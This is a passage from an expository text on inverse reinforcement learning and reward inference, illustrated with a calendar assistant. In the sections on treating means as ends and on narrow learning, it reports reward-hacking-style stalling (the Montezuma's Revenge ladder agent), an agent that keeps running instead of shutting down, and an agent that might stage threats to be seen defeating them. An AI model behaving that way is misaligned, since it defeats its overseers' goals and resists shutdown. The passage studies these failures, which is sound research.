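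Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general trick in 1999 and called it *potential shaping*. A potential Φ assigns any number you like to each state, except that it must be zero where the process ends. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the new reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

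R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, the free morning has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0. Entering the free morning therefore adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it takes away 10. Over a whole sequence of states, these changes cancel out:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the person can't change where they start. Every policy's total moves by the same amount, so the same policy is still best.

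Someone who keeps the morning free and then answers email gains 9 and loses 0.9 × 10, for a total of 0. The person who wants the report would also get 0 from such a morning. The subtraction is essential, because an observer that kept the 9 but dropped the −10 would have a different reward function, under which a wasted free morning is as good as a productive one.

### How much stays open

The table shows one alternative, but there are infinitely many. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for people who choose as the maximum causal entropy model assumes. Take the person's policy, and pick any value function v at all. Exactly one reward function produces both. With rewards scaled so that β = 1, it is

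r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

If v is zero everywhere, only the logarithm remains. This is how Rawat and Rust construct the reward function in their trivial example, where it merely records the person's old habits.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With ten possible calendars and three slots in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy has only two independent probabilities per calendar, since the three must sum to 1, so the observer has 20 numbers from which to infer 30. The ten missing numbers are the values of the ten calendars. Cao and colleagues conclude that the fundamental challenge of IRL is to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

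*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. It treats the ambiguity as a property of the model, so a better estimation method could not remove it.

Someone who chooses perfectly reveals even less than someone who makes random slips. In the table, a perfect chooser declines the meeting whether the reward for accepting it is 4 or 8. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person accepts less than 1% of the time in the first case and about 27% in the second, so the observer could tell the cases apart. Skalse and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which shifts reward between the outcomes of an action without affecting the average. For example, if the colleague is equally likely to confirm or decline a booking,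 a reward of 4 if they confirm and 0 if they decline has the same average as a reward of 2 either way.

A short horizon reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case with a fixed number of steps, where the potential can differ from one step to the next and only has to be zero after the last. If the person cares about only a single step, the remaining ambiguity is a constant for each calendar, added equally to the reward of every open slot, so the observer can work out how much better one slot is than another. This case is rare, though, because most people who book meetings care about what happens next.

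### Watching the person in other circumstances

The two people in the table may act differently if their circumstances change. Suppose both become impatient and their discount factor falls to 0.2. For the one who wants the report, declining is now worth only 2, so they accept the meeting for 4. The one who wants the free morning still gets 9 for declining, so they still decline. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior driven by the same reward function under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for this, including when only the discount factors differ.

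Experimenters can also choose the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze to learn what motivates it. If any maze is allowed, a few well-chosen ones remove all the ambiguity that experiments can. The reward function may not need to be fully identified, either. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently varied environments will work in new ones, even if part of it stays undetermined.

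Whether a change of environment reveals the goal depends on what the observer attaches rewards to. Suppose another booking already fills the morning, so declining the meeting no longer frees it. Someone who wants the report will now accept. If the observer attached the 9 to declining, it will predict the wrong choice, and the error can correct it. If it attached the 9 to arriving in a free morning and the −10 to leaving one without the report, it will correctly predict acceptance and learn nothing. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that reward depends only on the state and the action. If reward can also depend on the state the action leads to, potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing behavior in more mazes would not help.

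Skalse and colleagues are even more pessimistic about that case. If an action's outcome probabilities change, then for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, and a learning method with sensible built-in preferences might never pick such a perverse function. Still, a calendar assistant can't rearrange someone's job to find out what they want, so it has to wait for something to change, such as a colleague's office day moving or a deadline passing.

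### What a short window leaves out

Suppose an observer watches a stretch of T steps. If the person plans beyond it, what they are choosing between is

Σ γᵗ · r(s_t, a_t) + γᵀ · V(s_T)

The sum covers the rewards inside the window, and V(s_T) is the value of the state the person is in when the window ends. An observer that drops V(s_T) has to explain the whole choice by those rewards alone.

In the earlier choice between meeting at ten and meeting at four, four o'clock is worse by 1 point on the day itself but better by 0.9 × (6 − 2) = 3.6 points because of what follows, so it is better by 2.6 points overall. A one-day observer will eventually conclude that the person likes four o'clock 2.6 points more than ten. This gets even the direction of the preference wrong, and more bookings of the same kind only make the observer more certain of it.

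Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted person, because they make each action's probability depend only on its immediate reward. This amounts to giving every state the same value. They also show that a fixed horizon can help to determine a reward function that doesn't change over time, but one of their conditions is that the observer already knows the final reward, which depends on the state the person is in when the horizon ends. Narrow IRL is meant to avoid modelling that reward by inferring only near-term goals.

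### Getting stuck on the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that mistaking a person's means for ends can do serious harm, even though one might expect a system that rewards itself for a person's intermediate goals to at least go through the same steps as the person. The paper begins with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. But she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, and if she likes ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier kind.

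Their model has no discounting, and a policy's score is its average true reward per step over the long run. A state's value V* is then the total by which someone starting there and acting optimally can expect to exceed that average. A learned reward function r̂, the *proxy*, conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c · r̂ + k = (1 − δ) · r + δ · V*

Here r is the person's true reward function, and δ is the *degree of conflation*, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect which policy is best. At δ = 1, the proxy treats value entirely as reward.

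The example that Marklund and colleagues build has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*.

| State | True reward | Next state after *move* | Next state after *stay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise common state | Common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

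M is large and ε is small. The best policy always chooses to move. It stays in the common state for a long time, loses 1 passing through the instrumental goal, receives M, and starts again. A policy that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there gets an average reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment because no policy can do worse. Their Theorem 1 states that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the policy that is best under the proxy gets an average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

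The paper has no full numerical example, so this one applies its model to M = 20 and ε = 1/50. The proxy here is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1. A full cycle takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them in the common state.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/52, about 0.37 | 21/52, about 0.40 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
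| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

The proxy values the end 20 times as much as the means, but the agent stays at the instrumental goal because it can collect a reward of 1 there at every step and the reward of 20 only about once every 52 steps. The extended version that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy released in 2025 contains a formula for the tipping point, which here is a proxy reward of about 0.39 at the instrumental goal. By their definition, this proxy has a δ of about 0.10, and 0.07 would be enough to keep the agent there. The bounds in their proof are much more conservative and would require an M of over 800 for the same degree of conflation.

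### Where the confusion comes from

Theorem 1 takes the conflated proxy as given, while Theorem 2 concerns how a system might learn one. Marklund and colleagues consider a common way of training AI systems, in which a person sees two short fragments of behaviour and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that people compare the rewards within each fragment, but people also look ahead, as when someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age.

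Suppose both fragments start in the same state and last for one transition. The person compares the values of the two states reached, while the observer assumes that they are comparing rewards. The shared starting state cancels out, and the observer fits

r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V*(s₁) − V*(s₁′)

If the comparisons link all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant (δ = 1). In the three-state example, an agent optimizing this proxy stays at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²) (Theorem 3). With ε = 1/50, that threshold is only about 1.02, so the agent abandons almost any end worth pursuing. With longer fragments, the learned function mixes reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too.

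Two features of the environment make it this fragile. High-reward states are hard to visit often, and the agent can stay as long as it chooses in some states that have high value but well below average reward. The best real example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to use a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and it stayed on the top rung. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward. In a hypothetical example, an AI therapist treating obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly gets its patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, but never builds up to the longer periods that would cure them.

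In another hypothetical case, a person wants an agent to shut down. If the agent's proxy gives reward for steps towards shutting down, the agent may keep running so that it can keep taking those steps.

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They therefore show that slight confusion can be disastrous, but not how often it is. A calendar has the first feature only in some weeks. Reports are rarely due every day, but free mornings are always available.

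Potential shaping would have prevented the problem because it subtracts reward when the agent leaves a good state. In 2024, Knox and colleagues considered a proxy of this kind, the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best available action. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the advantage of moving on from the instrumental goal is 0 and that of staying is about −1.37, so the agent gets less reward by stalling. However, Marklund and colleagues report that Knox's team found agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

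### Comparing fragments and watching actions

Narrow IRL learns from people's actions rather than their preferences between fragments, so Theorems 2 and 3 don't apply to it directly. This difference matters most for the remedy that Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, which is for the observer to estimate both a reward function for what happens within a fragment and a value function for where it ends. They call the sum of the two parts the *bootstrapped return*. If a chess player prefers fragments in which the opponent loses a queen, the observer can attribute this to the value of the resulting position and assign reward only to victory.

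Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers a suitable reward function even if the person is wrong about the world, provided that their choices between fragments reflect how they imagine each fragment would continue. They tested it on a simulated grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed that it could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Their choices differed, yet the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward scale. Learning was faster when both fragments ended in the same state, because the value of that state then cancels out, leaving only the rewards to compare.

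Someone watching a calendar never gets such a comparison. Each booking leads to its own future, so the observer sees only the sum of the booking's reward and the value of that future. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare fragments by the rewards inside them, with Boltzmann noise, enough comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, which rules out potential shaping. An observer who has only actions can't rule it out, even with an exactly correct model of behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy note that actions don't necessarily reveal whether the person is achieving their goals, and that separating goals from beliefs may therefore take stronger assumptions in IRL.

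The confusion itself does carry over to actions. If each available action has only one possible outcome, choosing one action over another is much like comparing two single transitions from the same state. An observer that looks one step ahead and attaches reward to the states reached will then learn differences in value as if they were rewards, for the same reason as in Theorem 2. An observer with a long enough horizon and a good model of the consequences need not make this mistake, but it would have to do most of the planning that narrow IRL was supposed to avoid.

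### Does a short horizon keep the agent moving?

The stalling in Theorem 1 concerns an agent that maximises its average reward forever, but a narrow assistant would presumably plan over days. In the same example, with M = 20, ε = 1/50 and a proxy reward of 1 at the instrumental goal, suppose that the agent starts at that goal and has ten steps in total, including the present one, with undiscounted rewards. This calculation is again not from the paper.

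| Plan | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for all ten steps | 10 | −10 |
| Move at once | about 24 | about 21 |
| Wait, and reach the terminal goal on the tenth step | 29 | 11 |

Because the deadline is fixed, the agent waits until the last moment and then moves, rather than stalling forever. It loses about half of the true reward it could have had, but it still reaches the end.

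This depends on the deadline staying where it is. If the agent makes a new ten-step plan at every step, the best plan is always to wait a little longer, so it never leaves. The same happens with any rolling window of three steps or more. With a two-step window, the agent moves immediately, because the next step is its only chance to collect the 20. Discounting works better than a rolling window here. With γ = 0.9 and no cut-off, waiting one more step earns 1 but reduces the value of everything that follows by a tenth, a loss of more than 2, so the agent moves at once. It stalls only when γ is above roughly 0.97.

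A discussion under Cotra's summary touched on the same question for narrow *reinforcement* learning, where a human rates the agent's choices as it makes them. One commenter worried that the agent would create situations in which some action looked especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it. The reply was that this could happen, depending on how far ahead the agent looks and how its rewards are calculated. An obvious choice that would avoid the problem is to reward each step by how much better the new state seems to a human than the old one. Creating a threat and then removing it returns the world to where it started, so the rewards add up to zero.

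An objector pointed out that maximising the sum of these differences is the same as maximising the value of the final state, which narrow methods were meant to avoid. The reply was that the aim is roughly human-level behaviour under human-level oversight, and optimising human value judgements over short horizons seemed fine for that.

The three-state example gives some support to both sides. If the agent looks one transition ahead and uses accurate value judgements, it moves on from the instrumental goal, because the terminal goal is worth about 1.37 more, and so behaves exactly as the person would want. But if it looks two transitions ahead and replans after each one, it prefers to be at the terminal goal at the end of the window rather than halfway through, so it waits again each time it replans. The horizon therefore has to be very short here, and the human judgements have to account for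 everything beyond it.

### When a means loses its point

A system that handles means correctly today can still go wrong when those means stop serving their ends. In a discussion of Christiano's distinction between ambitious and narrow learning, Wei Dai gave the example of US dollars, which Dai would stop valuing if they could no longer buy anything. Dai asked how a system that learns instrumental goals would know that this had happened. "By default, it doesn't," Shah replied, adding that someone would have to work actively to keep the system doing what people want. Shah knew of no literature on the subject.

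Dai asked whether users would have to anticipate such changes. After a massive devaluation, a system that still valued dollars might sell everything else its user owned to get more of them. Shah thought the user would have to supply new data, but that the system could plausibly work out when it needed some. Until then, it could carry on as before and try to keep options open where it was unsure. Dai doubted that it could learn to keep options open. Shah was picturing a slight shift in someone's priorities, where following the old goals causes errors that build up over time, rather than a sudden change that makes following them catastrophic.

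Shah's picture is more realistic for a calendar assistant, since a few needlessly free mornings do little harm. Dai's question is harder to answer for a system that controls money. Every purchase before the devaluation is consistent both with wanting dollars for their own sake and with wanting what dollars can buy. Only the person's behavior after the devaluation distinguishes the two, and the system may already have acted by then.

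Asking would be quicker than waiting for new behaviour. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) makes this point with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie that was unsure what the king wanted could have checked whether he meant food as well. A system needs some reason to become unsure before it will ask. The calendar assistant could note that the free mornings began when the report was assigned, and ask about them once the report is finished. It would then have to record what the mornings were for, as well as that the person wanted them.

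## Which human mistakes mislead the inference, and in what direction?

Even when a person always chooses well, their choices don't fully reveal their goals, and real people also make mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on the task. Christiano thinks a simple model of error is good enough in sufficiently narrow domains, where people can behave approximately rationally. Such a model can work for driving from A to B, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because those decisions have consequences far beyond one simple domain.

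Booking a meeting is closer to driving than to designing a city. But one of Christiano's reasons for caution applies to small tasks too. He says human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes, not from a rational agent plus some noise.

### Random slips and a habit

Random slips mostly cancel out over a long record, but mistakes that recur in the same direction add up. If the observer misjudges only how noisy the person's choices are, the inferred reward function will be too large or too small but otherwise correct, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

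In the earlier example with three openings, goal E was meeting early and goal C was avoiding clashes. Suppose the person wants C, and 60% of the time they split their choices evenly between the two slots without a clash. The other 40% of the time, they ignore C. In one version of the example, they then pick any of the three slots at random. In the other, they click the first slot in the list out of habit, and that slot is always Tuesday at 9am. As before, the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.

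The evidence is easiest to add up as *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of E's probability to C's. Each booking shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, and a positive shift favours E.

| Slot | Shift towards E | Frequency with random errors | Frequency with the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9am | +2.35 | 13.3% | 40% |
| Tuesday 3pm | −0.65 | 43.3% | 30% |
| Thursday | −1.65 | 43.3% | 30% |
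| Average shift per booking | | −0.68 | +0.25 |

With random errors, 20 bookings typically make the true goal, C, over 800,000 times as likely as the wrong one, E. With the habit, they give odds of about 150 to 1 for E, although the person ignores their goal just as often. About a quarter of 20-booking records with the habit would still favour C, but the observer becomes more and more certain of E as the record gets longer.

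The observer eventually settles on C only if the habit rate is below about 33%, and even then more slowly than it should. A modest habit can mislead the observer this much because 9am is the worst slot for someone avoiding clashes. The observer expects such a person to pick 9am only 6% of the time, so each 9am booking multiplies the odds of E by about 10.5.

Boltzmann rationality also treats every booking as a separate decision. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. A model with a fixed reward function that favours short routes still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because earlier choices don't affect its predictions. An observer that is inferring the goal will instead count the same decision several times. Four 9am bookings multiply the odds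 of E by about 12,000, but if the person decided once and then repeated the booking without thinking, the factor should be closer to 10.5.

### Estimating how careless the person is

The observer could estimate β from the bookings instead of fixing it at 1. For the person with the habit, the best fit under goal C is β = 0, meaning random choice, because they pick a clash-free slot only 60% of the time, less often than the two-thirds expected from a random chooser. Under goal E, the best fit is about 0.15. With these estimates, the odds for E after 20 bookings are about 1.2 to 1 instead of 150 to 1.

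This removes nearly all the false confidence, but the observer still hasn't identified C. The little evidence that remains wrongly favors E, and the odds for E would reach 100 to 1 after about 600 bookings.

Research with simulated and real people supports estimating β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) first measured β from feedback people gave for goals the observer already knew. When the feedback was poor, using the measured β led to much better inferences than assuming β = 1. They report that it also helped when the errors were systematic.

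They also prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore recommend that an observer who has to guess β err on the low side. If the person with the habit took such a test by scheduling meetings to avoid clashes, the measured β would be zero. The observer would then avoid being misled by the person's bookings, but would also learn nothing from them.

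A low β can also mean that the list of goals is too short, as with the dots in the maze. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's possible goals don't include staying near the table. The estimated β is then low for every goal, so the robot can detect that none of its goals explains the push well, but it can't infer what the person wants. With a richer set of goals, a wrong goal may explain the push fairly well, and the robot may then attribute the remaining mismatch to slight noise.

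### Acting on a false belief

People act on what they believe, and an observer that assumes they know the facts can mistake the result of an action for its purpose. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café, not knowing it has closed. The observer may conclude that they wanted a walk. It may also conclude that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords intends to keep resetting them.

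Some actions have several such explanations, each suggesting a different preference. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. In the calendar example, suppose the person books a meeting with a colleague for Thursday, thinking the colleague will be in the office. If the colleague now works from home on Thursdays, an observer that knows this will take the booking as evidence that the person doesn't care about meeting face to face.

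The person may also be wrong about their own preferences because they are still discovering them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe someone who tries films in many genres before finding that they like thrillers most. An observer that treated every early choice as nearly optimal would infer a taste for variety.

What the observer can learn here depends on how the person learns. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can then learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better that option is than the others. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates converge on the truth, the observer can also recover the size of the differences, up to a constant.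 The weaker result may be enough for a calendar assistant that only has to propose the best slot, but if that slot is taken, the assistant also needs to know how the remaining slots compare.

### Options the person never considered

An observer compares each choice with the alternatives, so it has to know what the alternatives were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An observer that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

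The same thing can happen if an observer overestimates what someone is able to do. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the observer may then conclude that the person strongly values not doing something they can't do.

In the worst case, the observer infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person's phone shows only two openings, Tuesday at 9am and Monday at 8am. Both clash with something, but Monday's clash is worse, so they choose Tuesday. The observer thinks they were choosing between Tuesday at 9am, Tuesday at 3pm and Thursday. Tuesday at 9am was the better of the person's two options for goal C, but it is the worst for C on the observer's list, so the observer's odds of E rise by a factor of 10.5.

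Freedman and colleagues measured the effects of such errors in four small grid worlds, where simulated people demonstrated routes past patches of lava. They compared an observer that had the wrong list of possible routes with one that had the right list. *Regret* was the true reward lost by acting on the first observer's conclusions instead of the second's. It was zero in at least half of the runs for every type of error, because the observer's conclusions usually changed too little to alter which route it judged best.

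The exception was the type of error in the phone example, where the best option was only on the observer's list and the person had considered options that the observer left out. The average regret was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7. When the observer's list included all of the person's options plus a better one they hadn't considered, the average was 0.23 and the maximum was 1.6.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a longer list. In the phone example, suppose the observer adds Monday at 8am, with a score of 3 under goal E and −1 under C. Monday's slot is earlier than Tuesday at 9am and has a worse clash, so booking Tuesday at 9am now multiplies the odds of E, the wrong goal, by about 4 instead of 10.5.

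Most of the lists in these experiments were random, but people don't overlook things at random. In one more realistic test, the simulated people considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, although a different route would have avoided the lava. They demonstrated a long route through lava, and the regret was 0.67.

### Temptation and putting things off

Ordinary discounting shrinks a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, so a person has no reason to abandon a plan just because time has passed. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the first day of delay matters much more than later ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of dividing a reward by 1 + d if it arrives after d days. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in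 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

This can make a person seem not to care about something that they care about a good deal. Suppose writing a report costs 1 point of effort and brings a reward of 2.5 the next day. With the same discounting, the person compares two plans:

- Write it today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25
- Write it tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33

The person decides to write the report tomorrow. The next day they face the same comparison and put it off again, until the deadline is so close that they can't delay any longer and they do the work. Someone without this bias would start at once if the reward were worth more than the effort. An observer that assumes the person is unbiased will take the delay as evidence that the report is worth less than 1.

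Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a paper and finishes it on the last. One model treated her as optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. Finishing the paper was her most informative action, but it only moved the model's estimate of how much she cared back to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed her whole record to noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

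Temptation can also make the less preferred option the more frequent choice. Evans and colleagues imagined people looking for lunch. One takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another expects to be tempted and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In a later example, a person goes to the donut shop twice and reaches the café once, by the longer route. A model that allows only for random mistakes infers that the person prefers donuts, and can explain the detour only as an accident. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

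Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54% thought that the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is hard to distinguish from an even split. A separate experiment with 120 people gave clearer results. When participants had already seen the person go to the café twice, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the next trip. So people seem to allow for temptation when they interpret behaviour, but this doesn't show that they are right.

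Whether the donuts were a mistake is also debatable. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. The regret is good evidence that smoking isn't what they want on reflection, but a record of their actions may not show that regret. A narrow assistant that corrects only errors the person would recognise needs evidence of the regret before it intervenes.

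### Looking too few steps ahead

If the person looks less far ahead than the observer assumes, the observer underestimates how much they want the later results. In the earlier choice between meeting at ten and at four, someone who thinks only about the day of the meeting picks ten, which is 1 point better that day. An observer that assumes they considered both days, with γ = 0.9, has to conclude that four o'clock is better by less than about 1.1 points the day after, when the real difference is 4 points.

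In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in a small grid world with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the large reward and heads for the smaller one. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

People also plan with an incomplete picture of their surroundings, which can mislead an observer even in driving, Christiano's example of a task where a simple error model works. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. They gave a standard IRL method the true rewards for reaching the destination and avoiding obstacles, then let it fit the driver's noise, discount factor and a bonus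 for driving on ice between traffic cones. With that bonus, the method could attribute the effects of the driver's inattention to a liking for ice.

Even so, it reproduced the driving poorly. The real driver crossed the two icy patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted one went over the first and largely avoided the second. It was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Some mistakes, then, can't be explained as unusual preferences, even when the observer can adjust several settings at once. But Banerjee and colleagues picked this scenario to show that IRL can fail, so it doesn't show how often inattention causes such failures on real roads.

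### Good choices for reasons that weren't recorded

An apparent mistake can also be a good choice made for a reason the observer can't see, like the dentist's appointment in the earlier example. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. In it, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

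Benac and colleagues developed a method that assumes the experts chose well and estimates how much information must be missing. It first fits one reward function to all the records. It then looks for the smallest adjustments, separate for each patient, that would make the recorded choices look optimal. On data from intensive care, where doctors were treating low blood pressure, it gave these results:

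| What the observer could see | Choices matched before adjustment | Choices matched after | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The better match is not very surprising, since large enough adjustments fitted to each patient's record could explain almost any behaviour. The size of the adjustment, in the last column, is more informative. It hardly changed when the observer gained measurements of little relevance, but fell by more than half when the observer gained the relevant ones. In a simulated navigation task, the adjustment was also more than twice as large when the experts knew two hidden facts as when they knew one.

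The method can't recover the missing information or show whether the doctors chose well. The same data would also fit careless doctors, and Benac and colleagues say the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more. For a calendar assistant, it seems sensible to trust the person at first, because they hear about absences and deadlines in the corridor, while the assistant has access only to the calendar.

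The observer may also lack information about results, which again makes means look like ends. Steinhardt and Evans note that records of web use might show someone reading course notes every day but not passing the exam later. They also imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer that thinks this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A slightly flawed model of the real plan could easily do worse, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that the observer has found the right goal.

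### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Random slips can reveal more about what a person wants than perfect choices do, as in the earlier choice between a meeting and a free morning. Systematic biases can too, if they make the person's behaviour depend more on what they want. Chan and colleagues tested this by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time to make simulated people, for example, too optimistic about chance events, too short-sighted or too convinced of their own control. The simulated people faced 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. In the first tests, the observer knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was.

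Seven of the eight types of bias, at one or more strengths, made a person's actions reveal more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person's actions did. The exception was a model based on prospect theory, in which people perceive gains and losses unevenly. With 30 recorded actions and each bias set to its most informative strength, optimism was the most informative, followed by a distorted sense of control and Boltzmann noise. Many other settings made the inference worse.

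Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. The log loss is higher when the observer gives less probability to the true weight. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability, which would be 25% for a pure guess.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Probability given to the true weight |
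|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars regardless of the weight on speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. When the driver planned fewer steps ahead, one who cared enough about speed tried to overtake the car in front by going off the road, while one who cared less merged normally.

These benefits depend on a good behavioural model. When the observer assumed ordinary Boltzmann rationality instead of the actual bias, its inferences became much worse, sometimes so bad that it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. In many cases, an imperfect model still gave better inferences than the Boltzmann assumption, such as when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, or knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for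 it. The people in all these tests were simulated, and real people combine several biases, some of which nobody has described yet.

Modelling a mistake correctly can help a lot. Suppose the observer knows that the person who clicks on the first slot does so 40% of the time, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 for their other choices. A 9am booking is then only weak evidence for E, because the person would often make it out of habit anyway, while a Thursday booking counts against E as strongly as before. The odds from the same 20 bookings are now typically nearly 8,000 to 1 for the right goal, instead of 150 to 1 for the wrong one.

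Inferring such a habit from the bookings alone is harder than being told about it. But a calendar assistant usually controls the order of the slots it lists, and could shuffle them each time. The habit would then favor each slot equally often, as in the version with random errors, and even an observer that didn't account for habits would settle on C.

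## How large an error can a small departure from the assumption cause?

The first-slot habit was a large departure from the observer's model, since the person ignored their goal in 40% of bookings. But every behavioural model of a real person will be at least slightly wrong. A calendar assistant can work with a rough model of its user if small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward function. If small mistakes can cause large ones, the assistant could infer a very inaccurate reward function even with a very good model.

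In 2024 Skalse and Abate put the question formally. Suppose the person has a true reward function R\* and turns it into behaviour in some way g, while the observer assumes a different way, f. Given an unlimited record, the observer learns the person's policy exactly and returns a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under its own model:

f(R_h) = g(R\*)

The model f is *ε-robust* to g if R_h is within ε of R\*, whatever the person's true reward function is. The definition also requires that this distance would stay within ε if f were correct, and that the person never does anything that is impossible under f. How large an error a small departure can cause depends on how we measure the distance between reward functions.

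### When two reward functions are close

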